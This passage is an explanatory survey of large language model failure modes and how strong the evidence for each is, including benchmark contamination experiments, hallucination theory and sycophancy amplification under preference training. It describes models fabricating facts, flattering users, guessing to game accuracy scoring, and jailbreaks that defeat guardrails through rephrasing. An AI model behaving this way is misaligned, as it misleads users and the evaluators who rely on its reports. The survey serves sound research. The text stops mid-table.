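# Documented failure modes of large language models and the strength of the evidence for each

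## What a failure mode is and what counts as evidence for one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models and are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly audience at 1.2 billion people. Users and researchers report that the models fail in recurring ways, such as inventing facts, agreeing with whatever the user has just claimed, or answering the same question differently at different times. The evidence behind these reports ranges from careful experiments to a single screenshot, and telling them apart requires a few definitions and some basic arithmetic.

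### How developers make and test a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when it predicts the text incorrectly. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

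Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples, then reward some outputs and penalise others. Where software can check the result, as in mathematics or programming, they can reward correct answers. Elsewhere they mostly use human feedback to reward the answers people prefer. People often prefer correct answers, but several of the failures below involve cases where they prefer incorrect ones. Developers then build the model into a product with additions such as web search and filters that block harmful content. Researchers who test the model alone may therefore see failures that the product's users never encounter, and miss failures that users do encounter.

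Most testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 of them and treats each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the reference exactly. The link between the phenomenon and the task is often weak. Of the benchmarks with a definition of the phenomenon, 47.8% used a contested one.

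Exact matching is the most common metric in Bean and colleagues' collection of benchmarks, which ends in 2024. 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part, but it can't measure whether a reply is flattering. Researchers need human raters or an LLM judge for that. An LLM judge is a language model that receives another model's answer and scoring instructions, then returns a score or a label. In the same collection, 17.1% of benchmarks used an LLM judge at least in part. LLM judges are cheap and fast, but they also make mistakes, some of which are described below.

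### Six failures

A failure mode is a way of going wrong that recurs under conditions someone can describe, such as a drop in accuracy whenever a maths problem contains an irrelevant sentence. A single wrong answer on its own is just an error. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which presents an automated method for finding weaknesses, defines a failure mode as a structured set of cases on which a model fails consistently. To find where the set ends, the method looks for similar cases that the model gets right.

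Lists of failure modes are plentiful. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, sort failures of reasoning by whether they are fundamental, specific to an application, or a matter of robustness, and Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, names fifteen that affect software built on the models. A developer can learn from such lists what to look for, though not how often to expect it. Six failures matter here:

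- Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden tests in a model's training data. The model can then score well by reproducing what it has memorised.
- Inconsistency means giving different answers to the same question when someone repeats it, or rewords it without changing the meaning.
- Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a false statement presented as fact. A reference to a paper that nobody wrote is the standard example.
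- Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. It covers both confirming a user's wrong sum and calling a hopeless business plan brilliant.
- Engagement-seeking is behaviour that prolongs or multiplies conversations without serving the user's purpose, such as an emotional appeal when the user tries to leave. The second half of the definition does the work, since a helpful chatbot also brings people back.
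- Brittle guardrails are safety measures that give way under pressure. A guardrail is training or filtering meant to make a system refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets an answer anyway. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

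These failure modes overlap. A chatbot that confirms a user's false belief has both stated a falsehood and agreed too readily, so a researcher who allows only one label per reply has to choose between the two.

Contamination differs from the other failure modes because it is a failure of measurement as much as of the model. A model that has memorised a test may still serve its users well, but its score is no longer reliable evidence of its ability. Bean and colleagues therefore treat contamination as a threat to the validity of benchmarks, and they expect it to happen even when developers act in good faith. They also count subtler routes, such as memorised fragments of an answer or years of tuning methods to one popular test. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, according to the Safety Report. Having a test in the training data can also hide other failures by making a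 model look consistent or free of fabrication.

### Four claims that one transcript can't settle together

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and gets a neatly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. The lawyer saves the conversation, notes the model version and date, and searches court records to confirm that the case isn't real. What has the lawyer shown?

That the failure exists, certainly. This model produced this fabrication, and no statistics could add to that or take it away. (Strictly, one transcript shows that the failure can happen. Showing that it recurs, as the word "mode" implies, takes a few more.)

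The transcript doesn't show how often the failure happens, because it records one failure and not the number of occasions on which it could have occurred. People share strange replies and not the thousands of dull ones, so a collection of shared transcripts doesn't help much either. Measuring prevalence, the share of relevant uses in which a failure occurs, requires knowing the number of those uses, and usually only the company that runs the product has that figure. A benchmark gives a failure rate only for its own prompts, which researchers may have written specifically to provoke the failure.

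The transcript is also weak evidence of why the model invented the case. The cause might be thin training data on that area of law, post-training that rewarded confident answers, a search tool that returned nothing, or chance, since a model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Any of these would produce the same text. Telling them apart requires "controlled" evidence, which means changing one factor, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the rate of fabrication changes.

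To show that a failure causes harm, a study has to follow what people did with the output and compare it with what would have happened otherwise. The lawyer in the example checked the citation and lost ten minutes, but another might have filed it in court. The harm a failure does need not depend on how often it occurs, since a rare failure can be catastrophic for the person it happens to while a common one is only a nuisance.

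### Three in twenty, and none in three hundred

When researchers count failures, chance can affect the results. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often have to estimate the uncertainty themselves.

If a researcher tries a prompt 20 times and sees 3 failures, the observed rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. True rates outside that range would make the observed result unlikely. At a true rate of 3.2%, a run of 20 would contain three or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and at 37.9%, it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 20 tries are therefore compatible with a failure that occurs about once in 30 attempts and with one that occurs more than once in three.

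This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. The simpler textbook formula, for an observed rate p in n tries, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it gives a range from slightly below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate, to 31%. The formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small tests to check how well it works. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian method instead, as the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes. For 3 in 20, Wilson gives roughly 5% to 36%, so choosing it over the exact interval changes little here.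 More data narrows the interval considerably. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), a model gets 264 of 300 cases (88%) right, and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

A model that doesn't fail in 300 tries could still have a failure rate of 1%. At that rate it would pass each try with probability 0.99 and all 300 with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.0% on the failure rate p, or 1.2% under the stricter two-sided convention. The textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the failure impossible.

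Even a 1% failure rate can produce many failures in a widely used product. Suppose a product has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in a hundred sends the relevant kind of request once in a given week. Of those 12 million requests, 120,000 would go wrong, or about 17,000 a day. A test that found no failures can be consistent with this rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. It adds that a prompt that looks harmless after one try can still have some small probability of producing the bad output, which will appear with enough repetition.

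### Errors that no interval covers

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. Relying on one means assuming that the tries are independent, resemble the uses one cares about, and were scored correctly. The last assumption is worth checking when an LLM judge did the scoring.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to measure how often twelve models wrote down a required part of a maths problem in their working and then dropped or misused it in a later step. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked each answer right or wrong and quoted evidence for each type of failure. Native speakers of the eleven test languages then assessed 179 of the transcripts. The judge and the humans agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement). They agreed barely more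 than chance on whether a wrong answer showed the failure being studied, with a kappa of 0.09.

A second set of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66, so people could apply the category fairly well. When Beesetty gave the same judge model the humans' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second set of humans rose from 0.15 to 0.64. This small controlled comparison indicates that the model's low agreement was mostly due to the original prompt. The two sets of instructions differed in several respects, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

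The headline rate was even less reliable. Half of the wrong answers showed evidence of more than one type of failure, and the scoring program gave each of these the matching label it tested for first. Across the six possible test orders, the share of failures given the label under study ranged from 26% to 76%.

Some of the failures came from faulty translations rather than from the models. One problem describes a litter of "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the spots. The reference answer was still 89%, while the translated text supported 11%. All twelve models scored zero on these items in both languages, though in Bengali they typically answered 11%, which was correct for the translated question. Of the 32 transcripts that people reviewed, the judge attributed 27 to the reasoning failure, while the two sets of human reviewers attributed 4 and 8.

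This study has one author and covers one category in school-level maths, and the 0.09 comes from one prompt. It gives a reason to trust a judged rate more when the researchers have compared the judge with people on that specific question. It doesn't justify dismissing all judges, especially since this one did so well at telling right answers from wrong ones. The independence assumption is also weak here, because the 2,316 graded records came from just eight underlying problems, varied by numbers and language. An interval that treats them as 2,316 separate draws would be far too narrow.

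### Four grades of evidence

The evidence on the six failures consists of mathematical arguments, controlled experiments, tests and audits of released models, trials with human participants, companies' usage data, and case reports and lawsuits. Each kind has different weaknesses, so a finding supported by two kinds of evidence is stronger than one supported by two results of the same kind. This report therefore uses four grades of evidence.

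A claim is *established* if at least two kinds of evidence support it, one of them controlled, in recent models. The evidence must include recent models because developers replace models quickly, and a new version may no longer have an old one's failure. A claim is *supported* if researchers have measured the failure systematically, but with only one kind of evidence or only on older models. It is *disputed* if measurements conflict, or if researchers define the failure so differently that their numbers measure different things. Even a heavily studied claim can be disputed. A claim is *anecdotal* if there are reported cases but no measurement of how often the failure occurs. An anecdotal claim may well be true, and well-documented cases may leave no doubt that the failure exists.

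This report grades the evidence for each claim about a failure mode separately, rather than giving the failure mode a single grade. For example, claims about fabrication include that chatbots invent legal citations, that they do so in a given share of legal queries, that post-training causes it, and that clients lose cases over it. The evidence for one of these claims can be excellent while the evidence for another is a handful of anecdotes.

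## Mathematical reasons to expect some of the failures

Researchers can show mathematically, without testing a product, that the way developers train and score models makes some failures likely. The most developed argument concerns fabrication. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training leads to false statements even when the training text contains none, and that popular benchmarks then reward models for guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

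### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof links generating text to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. In this task, half the statements come from the training text, which is assumed to be all true, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task, because it gives every possible text a probability. The classifier labels a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and invalid otherwise.

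Mistakes on this test imply mistakes in writing. If an error lands above the threshold, the model writes that error with at least that probability. True statements that land below the threshold cause trouble less directly. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match real frequencies, writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. But few of the ones it writes can be true, since there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Adding up both cases gives the bound:

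error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does. The bound is only informative when both subtracted terms are small. |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. Pre-training tends to shrink δ. If δ weren't zero, scaling the probability of everything above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and pre-training optimizes for such improvements.

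If people's birthdays appear nowhere in the training text, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid, including the true ones. True dates make up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound on the error rate is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

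Spelling is different, because it follows patterns that a model can learn from other words. Misclassification is then rare, and the bound predicts little or nothing.

### Facts that appear only once

The facts missing from a huge training set are hard to list, but the share of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how much is missing. Kalai and colleagues build on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many of the species in a biologist's sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts in the training data appear once, a base model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, or more. The errors need not be on the facts that appear once, since the model may have memorised those.

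The full theorem has correction terms. With N training examples and a once-only share s, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays with s = 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% with a million examples. It rises to about 18% with a hundred million, but with ten thousand the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The theorem also has a converse, that some algorithm achieves perfect calibration with an error rate not much above s, so there is little room to strengthen the bound. The theorem extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which covered neither prompts nor answers of "I don't know".

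The once-only bound gives no particular reason to expect invented references, the standard example of fabrication, even though models are notorious for them. Web pages, CVs and other papers tend to mention the same publication many times, so references that appear only once should be uncommon. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That may well be right, but it is a separate explanation from the bound.

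The bound doesn't make fabrication inevitable in products either. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never fabricate. The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated as a model of language, and post-training can also worsen a chatbot's calibration in this sense. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise states that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain.

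### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they still guess because most benchmarks reward it. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores better at any confidence above zero. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, though under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

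Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with and without an instruction that only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
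| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini trails because it abstains more often. When the instruction is added, it nearly stops abstaining and overtakes o4-mini.

The alternative is to charge for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. A model with probability p of being right then expects

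p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) Answering with 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering is better.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues stated such rules in the prompt to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

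The same experiment included a simple remedy in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the remedy cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the prompt did state the rule, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where it meant picking the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

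The arithmetic is correct. It is plausible that optimising for accuracy scores has made released models guess more, but testing this would require training two otherwise identical models, one to maximise accuracy and the other to maximise a score that penalises wrong answers, and comparing how often they fabricate.

### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining doesn't change the score. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0.

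Models have improved a lot since then. As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions correct. Those figures imply that it answers about 12% wrongly and abstains or gives partial answers on about 9%. This version dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old one, so an easier test doesn't explain the gain.

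Of the questions Fable 5.2 doesn't get right, it answers somewhat more than half (12 in 21) incorrectly. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, at particular settings. Next is LFM3-1.7B at 8%, which, judging by its name, has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer when it doesn't know, even if it knows very little.

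Two models released in September 2026 illustrate the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, because both would look like improvements if scored on accuracy alone. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had then measured, 67.2% on the older version of the benchmark. But it also attempted an answer on 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, and the two models' net scores were level. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 similarly abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

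### How preference training can amplify sycophancy

When developers train a model on human preferences, they typically reward it for preferred answers and charge it for drifting away from the model they started with. Call the size of that charge β. The best possible balance between reward and drift has an exact form:

new probability of an answer ∝ earlier probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": calculate the right-hand side for every answer, then scale the results so that they sum to 1.

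Suppose a user states a false belief. Before training, the model agrees half the time and otherwise corrects the user, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.25) = e² ≈ 7.4, which raises agreement from 50% to about 88%. With a stronger penalty for drifting, β = 1, agreement would rise only to 62%. If correction earned 0.5 more reward instead, agreement would fall to 12% at β = 0.25.

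Raters need only a slight preference for agreeing answers to produce that edge. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn pairwise choices into rewards, an edge of 0.5 means that raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. The trained model in the example agrees much more often than that, 88% of the time. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised that to about 7%.

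Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general version, in which answers of each type vary in reward, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrective ones. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.25 here is 4 in their paper.) When β is large, comparing the average rewards is enough to tell whether agreement will increase. When β is small, a few answers with extreme rewards can determine the result. For example, suppose every corrective answer earns 0.2, while 95% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 5% earn 2. Corrective answers have the higher average reward (0.2 versus 0.1), and at β = 5 agreement falls from 50% to 49.6%. At β = 0.25, it rises from 50% to 98.5%.

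Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They added a user's mistaken belief or challenge to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective answers to each, and scored the answers with the models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. That is a large share for questions with known answers, though the reward favoured correction on most prompts.

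The researchers then had the reward model pick the best of several answers. Picking from more answers made the selected ones more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Both results were in the predicted direction. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than its counterpart trained without it, but this is weaker evidence because it is a single comparison.

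The theorems assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and that training finds the exact optimum. Neither is true in practice, and Shapira and colleagues accept that this could change the predicted effects. They also derive a remedy that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to cancel the increase in agreement. In the first example, a deduction of 0.5 would return agreement to 50%. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, however, because users often only imply their beliefs and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

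### A limit on guardrails

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, within their framework, if training makes a behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some input can still elicit it. The framework treats a model as a mixture of distinguishable well-behaved and ill-behaved parts, which may describe real models only roughly. The proof covers only the model, so it doesn't settle what happens when a product adds separate filters.

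### From a pressure to a rate

Theory can establish that training or scoring pushes a model towards a failure, but it does not by itself establish how far a given product moves in that direction. That depends partly on how well the theory's assumptions fit the product.

*Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala's original framework for fabrication defines a fact as whatever the source documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The later version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes error-free training data and training dialogues that match users' prompts. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors when it fails. That seems reasonable, though they don't prove it. A more serious problem is that most people use post-trained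 models, which can be far from calibrated, and a large δ can then cancel the bound.

To predict a product's fabrication rate, one would also need to know how often users ask about facts missing from the training data, and how often a web search finds those facts. Predicting sycophancy would require the reward edge on the prompts that users actually send, the model's earlier rate of agreement and the value of β. OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update of April 2025 is consistent with the amplification mechanism but doesn't include those numbers.

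Failure rates have to be measured, and they depend heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that on launch day OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of available performance. Astra did better in both versions, but within hours Sol's reported rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times.

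## Experiments that produce a failure on purpose

An auditor who finds a benchmark's questions in a model's training data usually can't tell how much they raised the model's score, because nobody has trained the same model without them. Researchers can measure this kind of effect in a controlled experiment by giving the suspected cause, such as leaked test questions or a friendlier tone, to one version of a model and not to another.

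Few researchers outside the large AI companies can train a frontier model, so most of these experiments use small models or fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a fairly small set of examples). The experiments identify causes well, but it is less certain how far their results apply to products.

### Training on the test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. The copies replaced web text instead of adding to it, so all models of a given size were trained on the same amount of text.

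Scores stayed near zero up to about 10 copies and jumped to their ceiling at around 100. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so even 100 copies were a huge dose, about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest's. The maximum of 3,162 copies would fill 64% of the largest model's training text and would exceed the other models' entire training text.

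The researchers then reworded some problems while keeping the numbers, and changed the numbers in others while keeping the wording. On both kinds, contaminated models scored no better than uncontaminated ones, at 0.04% or less. They had memorised solutions without learning to do the maths. But models this small can solve only about two problems in 5,000 without having seen the solutions, so they had little ability to build on. The experiment can't rule out that a more capable model could learn something general from the same copies.

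A much smaller amount of contamination, a single copy of the test in the training data, had no visible effect on the scores. But almost all the models trained with that copy predicted the text of the solutions better than an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power, according to the researchers' extrapolation. Evidence that a model was trained on a test therefore doesn't prove that this raised its score.

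Fresh data weakened the memorisation. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained for up to 16 times longer on new text, uncontaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions and heavily contaminated ones got worse, because the copies now made up a smaller share of the training data. Extra text began to worsen predictions at 32 copies in the 34-million-parameter models, but at just 1 copy in the 93-million-parameter models. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similar effect. Above 10 copies, it worsened predictions of the test solutions but mostly improved predictions on problems with changed numbers, so a model's test score can fall while its ability rises.

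Scores also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with 10 copies or fewer, but cut scores by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination.

Raising the temperature reduced accuracy most on long solutions, because a model reciting from memory has to get every token right. If it picks the memorised token 99% of the time, it recites 100 tokens without an error 37% of the time and 400 tokens less than 2% of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400.

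Real models often become surer of a memorised text as they go along. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the average loss at token t, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability given to the memorised token, as

loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

Adding this up over a solution gives the chance of reciting all of it. If E is clearly above zero, the chance shrinks exponentially with length. If E is about zero, the chance depends on α. With A = 0.05 and α = 0.5, it is about 41% at 100 tokens and 15% at 400, and it keeps falling. With α = 2, it never drops below 95%, however long the solution is. Heavy contamination moved models towards this last case, and a higher temperature moved them back.

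The researchers tested one benchmark and trained one model for each combination of size and dose, so the exact position of the jump is uncertain. They also found that a widely used scoring program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. The developers have since fixed the program, but some scores from before August 2025 may be too low.

### Leaking answers that nobody could work out

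A correct answer to a MATH problem may come from memory or from reasoning. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, removes that ambiguity by using tasks whose answers can't be derived. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write a programming task with one value missing. For example, a program must keep all records above a threshold, and the options are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Attach an arbitrary key to the task, and let a private list decide which value belongs to that key.
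2. Run the program with each of the four values on hidden data. Keep the task only if one value always gives the required output and each of the others fails at least a quarter of the time.
3. Build 2,048 task families like this, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. Assign half of each to group A and half to group B.
4. Fine-tune two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. Adapter A sees the keys and correct values for group A, and adapter B sees those for group B. Each pairing appears 64 times, and both adapters get the same kind of unrelated material.
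5. Give every task to both adapters 16 times. Subtract the accuracy of the adapter that hadn't seen the pairing from the accuracy of the one that had.

Each task serves as its own comparison, so it doesn't matter if some tasks are easier than others. Random guessing would score 25%, and the adapters that hadn't seen a pairing scored between 24.6% and 25.0%. Seeing it helped in all four combinations of model and language, as these gains in percentage points show:

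| Model | Language | Original task | Reworded | Fields or tables renamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All twelve 95% intervals exclude zero, so the direction of the effect is clear, but the sizes are less informative. Singh ran the adapters at reduced strength, with scaling factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and used a temperature of 1.8 for Gemma on SQL but 0.7 everywhere else. Other settings would presumably have given different gains, and these choices may partly explain the differences between the two models. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each combination, so the intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

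### Why rewording removed only one of the gains

Rewording eliminated the gains in the MATH experiment but barely reduced those in LeakScale, because the two experiments changed different things. The small MATH models relied on a problem's wording and numbers to trigger the memorised solution. Rewording removed that trigger, and changing the numbers also made the memorised answer wrong. In LeakScale, the reworded and renamed tasks kept the same key and correct value, so a model that remembered the pairing could still use it. The remaining gain therefore shows recall in a new context rather than better programming.

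Real contamination could resemble either case. A model that recites a competition solution should do worse when someone rewords the problem. A leaked fix for a bug in a well-known software project is probably closer to LeakScale, since rewording the question leaves the names of the project and its functions in place. A large drop after rewording is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation, but a stable score doesn't prove that a model never saw the test.

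The experiments also differ in when the model sees the test material. Schaeffer's team mixed the test into pre-training, where later text can dilute it, while Singh added the information in concentrated form at the end of training. Mixing it into pre-training better represents a benchmark that ends up in a web crawl, while adding it at the end better represents test material that slips into post-training. Neither experiment measures how much contamination released models have, which requires audits.

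### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether a friendlier style makes a model less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing the content. They then used the rewritten replies to fine-tune GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

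The original models answered between 4% and 35% of factual questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warm training raised error rates by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after adjusting for model and task, was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

Some questions included a wrong belief, for example when a user asked for the capital of France and suggested London. Both versions of each model made more errors on these questions, but the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap also widened when users expressed sadness, to 11.9 points even without a false belief. It narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed deference to the model.

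The researchers checked several other explanations:

- Fine-tuning of any kind might do damage. They retrained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, and error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.
- The warm models might have become less capable. Their scores on general knowledge and school maths held up, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
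- The training might have weakened the guardrails. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877. Adjusting for length still left an increase of 7.0 points.

The cold-trained models are the most convincing of these controls because they show that retraining on the same conversations needn't reduce accuracy. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, whose cold version needed a lower learning rate. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the drops were smaller and less consistent.

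The researchers' definition of warmth included "validating language", which is already close to sycophancy, so some of the extra agreement with false beliefs may come from what they chose to train. That explains less of the increase in errors on questions where the user stated no belief. GPT-4o may also have dropped some corrections while rewriting the messages, and the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. The study is good evidence that this kind of warm training causes errors, and weaker evidence that every method of making a model warmer would.

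### What raters and judges reward

Preference training can amplify sycophancy if the people who rate answers favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in three public datasets of human choices between chatbot replies. An LLM judge scored how far each reply agreed with the user and assessed whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

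| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

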